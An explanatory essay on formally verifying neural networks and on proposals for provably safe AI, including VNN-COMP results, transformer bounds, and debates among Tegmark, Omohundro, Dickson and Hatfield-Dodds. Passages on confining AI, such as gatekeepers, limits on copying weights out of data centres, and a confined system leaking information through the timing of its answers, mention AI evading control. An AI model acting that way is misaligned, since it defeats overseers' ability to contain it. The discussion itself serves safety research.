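Another way to improve the bound is to keep x in the formula. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives 1, which proves the claim without splitting.

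Straight-line bounds are not always exact. On the same region, relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best bound that straight lines give is 0.75. Splitting the region at x = 0 lowers that bound to 0.5. The strongest verifiers therefore compute straight-line bounds, split the region or a unit if the bounds are too loose, and repeat. They also search for counterexamples, such as the input 0.9, which would refute a claim that y never exceeds 0.8.

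### Why the number of cases can explode

A relu unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. Thirty undecided units can produce about a billion combinations, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. Often many combinations are impossible. In the example above, the sign of x determines the case for both units, which leaves two combinations instead of four. But if each unit depends on a different input, every combination can occur.

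In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying relu networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no method is fast in every case, as with matching back-references.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit relu(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The expression x − 2·relu(x − 0.5) detects inputs that are neither true nor false, because it is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. A network can include a unit like the first for each condition in a long list, and the second expression for each variable. Checking whether all these outputs can be zero at once then amounts to checking whether the conditions can all be true together, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

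NP-completeness is about the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm at first allows a relu unit's input and output to disagree, then repairs the disagreements, and splits a unit only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system consists of 45 networks, each with 300 relu units, about 13,000 weights, and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft.

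The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool needed about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

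### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150.

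The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers and no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

The overall percentage hides large differences between networks:

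| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per problem | Most problems solved by α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
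| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | About 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | About 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Both tools solved every problem about the lattice networks, the largest of which has 67 million weights. These networks have only two inputs, though, and most of their weights are zero. The vision transformers are hundreds of times smaller than the largest lattice network, but all 3,072 numbers in the image can vary and their layers do more complicated calculations. VGG16 is the largest network in the contest, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

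Even the way a network is written can affect how hard it is to verify. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One set of verification problems uses networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, one of them labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35%. Verification still took a lot of computation. Even when allowed 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994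 of 60,000 questions about these and similar networks unanswered.

The properties are more varied than they used to be. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a field that dealt mostly with small changes to images. The 2026 problems also include whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the equipment's limits, and whether a controller keeps a system safe from every permitted starting state. These properties must still be conditions on the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

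### Who checks the verifier?

HOL4's kernel rejects any invalid proof step, no matter which program produced it. Most neural-network verifiers have no such check, so users who rely on their proofs have to trust the verifier's code, which is often large and optimized for speed.

As a partial remedy, when two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. The organizers therefore discover a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

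The competition can establish little when no counterexample turns up, as the vision transformer problems show. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of them, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be right, but its result can't be checked against known answers. The team that set the problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and warns that this version of the problem set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other networks.

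The scoring doesn't require a proof. SobolBox tests evenly spread sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay within the bounds. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, but SobolBox received full credit for confirming 115 ACAS Xu properties because its answers were correct.

Some problem sets now have known answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods, and a set of logic puzzles encoded as networks comes with correct solutions. Eventually, the organizers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

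### Transformers

Language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on information from the others. The network scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying numbers computed from both. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

In a relu network, each layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, both factors are uncertain. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, two possible upper bounds on their product are:

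- q − k + 1
- −q + k + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3, which is far too high, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the reverse is true. Using the smaller bound at each point would be more precise, but the smaller of two planes is not a plane, and keeping both doubles the work at every multiplication. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rewrites the smaller bound with a relu, since the smaller of a and b equals a − relu(a − b). This allows it to use methods developed for relu networks.

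Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT. For each of 1,400 tasks, they looked for the largest change to selected words that provably leaves the classification the same. A network represents a word as a list of numbers, and a proof covers every list within a certain distance of the original, including those of any synonyms within that distance. Their bounds were tighter than the previous best for most tasks but took more computing time. They still describe transformer verification as being "at a very early stage".

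In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) improve the bounds on softmax. Suppose attention averages two values, 1 and 5, and each gets a share of between 1 and 2 before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. The average is smallest when the 1 gets the larger share and the 5 gets the smaller, which gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 5)/3, or about 2.33. With K tokens, each share can be at its upper or lower limit, so there are 2^K combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that the smallest average can be found by sorting the values and trying K + 1 cut-off points, with shares at their upper limits for values below the cut-off and at their lower limits for the rest. For 128 tokens, this means 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10^38.

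They then verified small attention networks that recognize handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20% to 78% for a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1, and from 0.1% to 1.2% for one that distinguishes all ten digits. The new calculation is exact for the softmax step when only a range for each score is known. In a real network the scores depend on one another, and ignoring this makes the final bound looser.

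### The distance to a language model

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion, almost 3,000 times as many. It is more than five million times the size of the competition's largest vision transformer. The winner proved only 61% of the properties of the competition's vision transformers. At that rate, complete verification of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is far out of reach.

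Local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one, but a useful claim about a language model might be about every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try every prompt to prove such a claim. A grep matcher also accepts an unlimited number of strings, but its proof can use induction, because after each character, what remains is to match another expression of the same kind against the rest of the string. Nobody knows of a comparable description of what a language model has left to do after each token.

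One of the competition's sets, safeNLP, involves text but doesn't require verifying a language model. A larger model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 weights classifies them. In half of the set, the small network has to recognize questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other half concerns medical questions. Each region is a box around the numbers for one sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network, so they don't guarantee anything about a paraphrase that Sentence-BERT places outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point inside the box that no real sentence produces.

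Researchers have begun to prove narrow claims about parts of real language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a mechanism that handles quotation marks in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and replaces it with a small symbolic program. It then proves claims about this mechanism in the modified model for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proofs show more than running the model on those prompts would, because they also cover small changes to its internal numbers. The paper states that it does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

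*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for BERT-tiny (4.4 million weights) and GPT-2 (124 million). Its regions can be shaped to fit a set of paraphrases, instead of allowing the same small change in every direction. In a test on BERT-tiny, these regions revealed a difference between two parts of the attention mechanism that the usual regions did not. The bounds are not exact because the method has to approximate softmax and several other steps.

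### Shorter proofs through understanding

The methods so far treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers know how a network solves its task, they may be able to prove more with less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers with a single attention layer that have to output the largest of K input numbers. They set out to prove lower bounds on accuracy, such as "the network is right for at least 90% of all inputs".

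The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Suppose researchers discover that the network gives much more attention to larger numbers and then outputs the number that gets the most attention. Roughly, a proof can then check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which involves only 2,016 pairs. It also has to check that the network correctly outputs the number it attends to, despite some interference from the others. Inputs for which these checks are inconclusive count as errors, so the proven accuracy may be too low but can't be too high.

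*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation weakens this bound but doesn't make it invalid. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using the strength of the bound to measure how well researchers understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* extends this idea to explanations obtained by any other method.

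Gross and colleagues found that more understanding made proofs shorter, though they call their evidence preliminary. They could not much shorten the part of the proof about how the network produces its output from the number it attends to. Their main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network follows its mechanism only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose 10,000 deviations each change the output by up to 0.001. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way and add up to 10. Further layers can amplify the problem.

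Gross and colleagues suggest estimating a network's typical behavior rather than its worst case. That might work for larger networks, but it would no longer give a guarantee. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* keeps the guarantee by changing the network so that the mechanism in question is simple enough to verify.

### Rounding errors and unpredictable sums

Most verification theorems are about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, with a limited number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same prompt. If two tokens are almost tied, a small difference can change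 which one comes next, and so the rest of the answer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, considers this a serious problem for proofs about AI. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that conclusions reached by treating floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. He says he likes formal verification and objects to exaggerated claims for it.

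Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar argument in a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro which proposed, among other things, a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. He offered to bet that nobody would produce such a library with useful bounds by the end of 2026, citing the variety of number formats and the unpredictability of graphics processors.

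Omohundro declined to bet but replied that a proof doesn't have to predict the exact result. It can use an enclosure, a range that is certain to contain the result whatever order the numbers are added in. If the enclosure contains no unsafe values, the property holds on every run. He also pointed out that the number formats have precise definitions.

Omohundro is right about small networks. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But this is not yet standard. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's theorems assume real numbers, while most of their experiments use ordinary floating-point code. Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms make the same assumption. In 2026 the competition began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the network's output misses the required value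 by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The organizers concede that borderline cases may still depend on the software and processor they use.

Another participant in the discussion replied to Omohundro that for a large language model like Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit numbers, the ranges would grow until they included almost anything. As evidence, the participant noted that ranges already grow enormously in tiny models on toy tasks, although there the cause is imperfect weights and not rounding. Gross and colleagues met the same underlying problem, which is that a proof must allow for thousands of small errors all pushing in the same direction. The participant concluded that one would have to assume that rounding errors behave randomly. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary use, but it fails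 if an attacker can choose the order of the sums.

Omohundro agreed that simple ranges can be far too wide. He gave the example of x − x, which is always 0, although interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1. He expects better AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds, and splitting the region helps too. But nobody has demonstrated useful bounds of this kind for a model with billions of weights, and Omohundro acknowledged that trying to bound the behaviour of transformers may not be fruitful. He would rather have the AI system write a program or a simple control policy, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. Nobody would then have to prove anything about the network that wrote it.

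## Can the safety of an AI system be specified and proved?

Imagine a theorem prover that could prove any true statement about a network with hundreds of billions of weights. Its users would still have to give it a statement. They might want to show that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, but nobody has expressed that requirement in mathematics. This suggests that size isn't the main obstacle to proving an AI system safe. The argument has four steps:

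- A proof needs a specification.
- Grep has a short specification because mathematicians had already defined what it means for a string to match a pattern.
- Nobody has a comparable definition of harmless advice or harmless action.
- So even a complete proof about a network's weights could leave open whether the system is safe.

### How well the argument holds up

Formal verification requires a specification by definition, but the specification can be partial, like the memory-safety conditions that Kani checks in the Rust standard library. So even if safety can't be specified completely, that doesn't rule out proving something useful about an AI system.

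The verified grep's specification is short partly because it leaves out most of what GNU grep does. But a specification's length matters less than whether people agree that it is right. The seL4 proof needed hundreds of definitions, and the kernel's designers could still judge whether each one was right. Nobody has found a short specification of three-way diff that people agree on, and a missing specification can prevent a proof even for a program that small.

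Harmless advice is much harder to define than a correct merge. A nurse and a poisoner could both ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the same true answer would help both. A specification that covers only the text has to allow the answer for both or forbid it for both. A better one would have to cover who is asking and what that person does next.

One could instead define an answer as harmless if a panel of doctors would approve it. This definition is exact enough for an experiment, but a proof would require a mathematical description of how the doctors would judge every possible answer. A second network could imitate the panel, but the theorem would then show only that this network would approve the answers.

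Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees no reason in principle why mathematics couldn't describe values or relationships. He suggests that a sufficiently rich formal language could express the structure of most things people care about, even love. He also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. He is optimistic about what a formal language could express, but he doesn't supply the missing definition of harm.

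Such definitions may take a long time to develop. In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, one participant recalled that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler concepts. Omohundro replied that society doesn't have to settle every philosophical question now and could begin with exact rules for mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets. The participant objected that a correctly implemented voting system would do nothing about bioweapons designed by AI.

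The argument's conclusion is sound but limited. Even if the imaginary prover showed that a chatbot never prints any of a thousand listed sets of dangerous instructions, the chatbot could still give the same instructions in other words. But size also matters. Today's verifiers can't prove even simple properties of large language models, so a good definition of harm would not be enough on its own.

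### Properties worth proving anyway

The obvious reply is to prove the properties that people already know how to state. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that such proofs would be valuable long before anyone can formalize "don't harm humans". Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is an AI safety researcher. The table gives some of the properties that they and other supporters of the approach have suggested, with what a proof would leave open:

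| Property | What a proof would rule out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | Break-ins through software bugs | Someone steals or guesses a password |
| An AI program stops working after a set date | Later use on hardware that enforces the date | Harm before the date |
| An AI program runs only in a permitted area | Use elsewhere on hardware that checks its location | Harm inside the area, or a false location signal |
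| A DNA synthesizer never makes certain pathogens | Orders for those pathogens | Orders for other dangerous DNA |

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the login property quite easy to specify. They also report that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that only the correct code could unlock the missiles would have been valid, but it would have given little assurance because the code was so easy to guess.

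Partial proofs can still contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence, along with others such as expert assessment and forecasting. Formal verification can support claims about specified properties if the verified model corresponds to the system people run. Someone still has to argue that those properties, together with the other evidence, show that the system is safe enough.

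### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro's full proposal is far more ambitious than a list of partial properties. Their paper's subtitle calls it "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The path has three steps:

1. AI systems discover new knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.
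3. A global standard requires hardware and operating systems to run only code with such a proof. Riskier uses have to meet stricter specifications.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for narrower purposes, such as proving that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to physical actions. Their "provable contracts" are rules built into secure hardware, which check that an action complies with a specification before it takes place. A drone with such hardware could not take off without a proof that its flight met the rules.

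In this scheme, people remain in charge of the specifications, though AI systems help write them. AI systems may write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as about 300 lines of Python. Nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, just as nobody has to trust HOL4's tactics.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that this is the only path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have only finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AI system might find.

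The reasoning is sound for an exactly described finite machine, since one could in principle check every state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, and an attacker may have just as much trouble finding a violation. The theorem also applies only to the machine as described, so an attacker can exploit whatever the description leaves out.

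Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attack can work even when the chip's digital design is correct, because it exploits the physics of tightly packed memory cells. Omohundro proposes a formal model that includes the chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. That model would account for this attack, but it would be much harder to write.

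### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues published a broader framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which includes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. It has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

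A water tank example shows how these fit together. Suppose an AI system controls the tank's drain. In the world model, water flows in at up to 2 litres a minute, and an open drain removes 3 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 10 litres. Once a minute, a simple safety rule checks the level. If the tank holds more than 7 litres, the rule keeps the drain open for the next minute, whatever the AI system commands. Otherwise the AI system controls the drain.

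If the tank starts with at most 9 litres, the proof has two cases:

- If the tank holds 7 litres or less at a check, at most 2 litres flow in before the next one, so the level stays at or below 9.
- If it holds more than 7 litres but no more than 9, the drain is open and removes water faster than it can flow in, so the level falls.

By induction, the tank never holds more than 9 litres. The proof doesn't depend on the AI system's weights, so the system could be a network of any size. But if a storm brings in 4 litres a minute, a tank with 7 litres can reach 11 before the next check and overflow. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relies on was wrong about the inflow.

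### Could a proof show that DNA is safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses a powerful AI system to design a deadly virus. The group hires a laboratory to make the DNA, then releases the virus from drones. In their proposal, provable hardware and software could stop the plan at every stage. For example, the design software would reject any virus that wasn't provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesizer would not run without a proof of safety.

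In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will be able to produce such proofs in the near term. He mainly objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to check that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

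For DNA, the world model would have to predict what a new virus does to a human body, perhaps over several years. Dickson compares this with a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The proof would also need data about the body's starting condition, but several years of research at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

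Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of the hard work. Dickson replies that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but the obstacles to proving an AI system safe are modelling and measurement. Progress since then fits his description, because AI can now write proofs for many programs but people still supply most of the specifications.

Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect proof. A laboratory that buys a synthesizer has to know that the machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden change. Users of a chatbot on a distant server would have no direct way to check this.

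A defender of Guaranteed Safe AI replied that Dickson had set the standard too high, because checking a narrower property doesn't require simulating a human body. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens. Such a proof would be close to the theorem about grep. DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so software could search each synthesis order for sequences on a forbidden list, and a match would be as clearly defined as it is for lines of text.

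The reply works for the last row of the table above but not for the original claim. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about proofs that a design is safe for humans, and the attackers in their scenario use a newly designed virus, which may not resemble anything on the list. Dickson's objection to the broad claim therefore stands, although screening for known pathogens could still be worth verifying.

### Does the difficulty only move?

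Hatfield-Dodds is even more dismissive of the DNA proposal, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also objects to the framework in general, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather list the possible harms and ask directly whether each could happen. For the tank, he would ask whether more than 2 litres a minute can ever flow in, a question that no proof about the drain can answer.

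He finds the safety specification just as difficult. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests trying to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on protecting DNA synthesis from misuse. A researcher who studies dangerous sequences to defend against them may do many of the same things as an attacker.

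Hatfield-Dodds had turned down an offer to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. He supports the research as part of a varied portfolio, but thinks the paper is uncritical of formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. Goldhaber, a co-author, pointed to a passage in which the paper accepts that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees, such as extracting an understandable policy from a trained network. The paper leaves open, as a question for experiments, whether understandable policies or understandable world models are easier to obtain.

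In his reply, Omohundro agrees that attackers can break the assumptions of an engineering model. For instance, engineers know how a steel beam bends, but an attacker could tamper with the beam's manufacture so that it fails under an ordinary load. He argues that the formal model should include such possibilities, and that a security claim should always state which attackers it covers. For the most important infrastructure, he would prove security against any attacker that obeys the laws of physics.

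Much of the objection still holds after this answer, because every layer Omohundro adds to the model brings its own assumptions, which someone must also check against the world. In 2024, Dickson knew of no engineered system in the physical world with the kind of guarantee the framework's supporters wanted.

Moving a problem into a world model can still be useful, because an assumption is harder to miss once it is written down. The tank's world model includes a limit of 2 litres a minute, so an engineer can compare that limit with rainfall records or install a sensor that raises an alarm when the flow exceeds it. How much this helps depends on the domain. A few measurements can test the model of a tank, but nobody knows what to measure to test a model of how people will use a chatbot's advice.

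### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark and Omohundro never planned to verify large language models directly, because they consider the models' inner workings far too messy. They expect that the powerful AI programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. In the debate about rounding errors, Omohundro said he would instead have the network write a program with a proof. He argues that a system that can't produce the proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

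Tegmark developed this idea in a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*. He proposes that developers stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks and use them only to learn. Tegmark argues that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer. In the same way, vericoding could turn a network's knowledge into software that people can trust.

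There are two ways to get the knowledge out of the network. The network can write the program itself, as language models already do for many small tasks, or a second AI system can study the network's weights and reconstruct the algorithm, which Tegmark and Omohundro call artificial neuroscience. They acknowledge that the first method may require a system with at least human-level intelligence to put most of its knowledge into code. The method would then start to work only after the dangerous system existed.

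Tegmark is nevertheless optimistic, because he conjectures that more intelligent networks can extract a larger share of their own knowledge. He notes that cats can't write programs, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know as code. A superintelligent system might be able to express nearly everything it knows this way.

The examples of cats and people are weak evidence for a trend. Even if the share of knowledge that can be extracted from a network grows, the amount left in it can grow too. If one system can extract 20% of 100 units of knowledge, 80 units remain, but if a later system can extract 50% of 1,000 units, 500 remain. People might then be even more tempted to use the network itself.

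Extraction also doesn't supply a specification. For the rocket, engineers can state that it must reach the station within certain limits on speed and position, although they need a model of its flight too. A translation program has no such definition of success. One could prove that the extracted program always gives the same translation as the network, but the program would then repeat the network's mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro cite translation and chatbots as areas where learned systems outperform anything people know how to code, and nobody can fully specify a good answer in either area.

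The method is more promising where the requirements are clearer. Security protocols have precise goals, such as preventing anyone but the intended recipient from reading a message. Tegmark's group is working on verifying Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app. Verified messaging software would be useful even if no one ever extracts the knowledge of a superintelligent network.

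### Would anyone use the verified programs?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI systems that write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. He thinks people should use explicit programs where they do perform better, but neural networks would still handle the remaining tasks, and someone would have to deal with the risks of those networks. A participant in the discussion with Omohundro said the approach was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if every potentially dangerous application had to follow it.

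Tegmark and Omohundro argue that verified programs needn't be slower than neural networks. A network's great advantage is in learning, because small changes to its weights change its output smoothly, which lets training improve it gradually. Once training has found a good algorithm, an ordinary parallel program might run it just as efficiently. But this depends on the algorithm having a reasonably compact form outside the network. If a large network's performance relies on millions of details with no pattern, like the deviations that Gross and colleagues found in tiny transformers, a compact program might be worse at the task.

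The proposal would also limit competition. If all powerful hardware ran only proved code, no company could gain an advantage by skipping the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug regulation, where a company must satisfy regulators before selling a new medicine. They consider even very large costs acceptable if human survival is at stake. Such a rule would need wide international agreement and new hardware in many machines. One participant estimated that the whole programme would take at least five to ten years at the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro answered that AI systems would do most of the work. The participant agreed that they could do so for the proofs, but was more worried about changing people's habits and replacing equipment.

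### From tool to agent

A system that only writes programs or answers questions is often called tool AI, in contrast to an agent, which acts on its own. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the distinction won't last. Anyone with access to a capable tool can turn it into an agent with a short loop:

1. Describe the current situation to the tool and ask for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.
2. Send the commands to the robot.
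3. Record the result and return to the first step.

Each command program might be correct in the sense that the robot moves its arm exactly as the specification requires, but a theorem about one movement doesn't show whether a thousand movements together would cause harm.

Provable contracts offer a partial answer, because a robot with the right hardware would refuse any command that lacked a proof, so the loop would work only within the robot's safety specification. That specification has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. For example, if a bank lets an AI system transfer up to £1,000 at a time, the system can move £100,000 in a hundred permitted transfers. A limit on the daily total would prevent this and is just as easy to state, but a rule against defrauding anyone is harder to state. Every robot would also need this hardware, since the loop would still work with one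 that didn't check proofs.

### Verifying the systems around an AI model

Many of the properties people can state concern the computers around an AI model rather than the model's judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI systems. Without anyone having to define good advice, verified software could make it harder for an AI system to break into such places and harder for a thief to steal the system itself.

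RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the idea to data centers that house AI models. To protect the models against attacks by well-equipped states, it recommends strict separation between parts of the system, formal methods, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND considers the technology ready to use.

The specification needs care here too. A data centre that serves an AI model has to send out answers, so it can't forbid all outgoing data, but it could limit the amount. If a model has 405 billion weights of one byte each, copying them all through a channel that carries one gigabyte a day would take 405 days. Such a limit is easy to state, and engineers could prove that a small program enforces it. The proof would cover only the volume of the answers, not whether they were harmful.

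Other institutions are looking at similar uses. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts in the same year. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) raises the possibility that formal methods could put guaranteed limits around AI systems whose behaviour is unpredictable.

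Some supporters of formal methods now describe them as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but attackers may still exploit anything the specification omits or gets wrong about the world. For example, an AI system confined by verified software might send information through the timing of its answers. Even so, a system that has to find such a channel is in a weaker position than one that can exploit an ordinary bug.

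### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a goal similar to that of Guaranteed Safe AI. The agency wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies proposed actions before they take effect.

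In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme therefore shifted its attention to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

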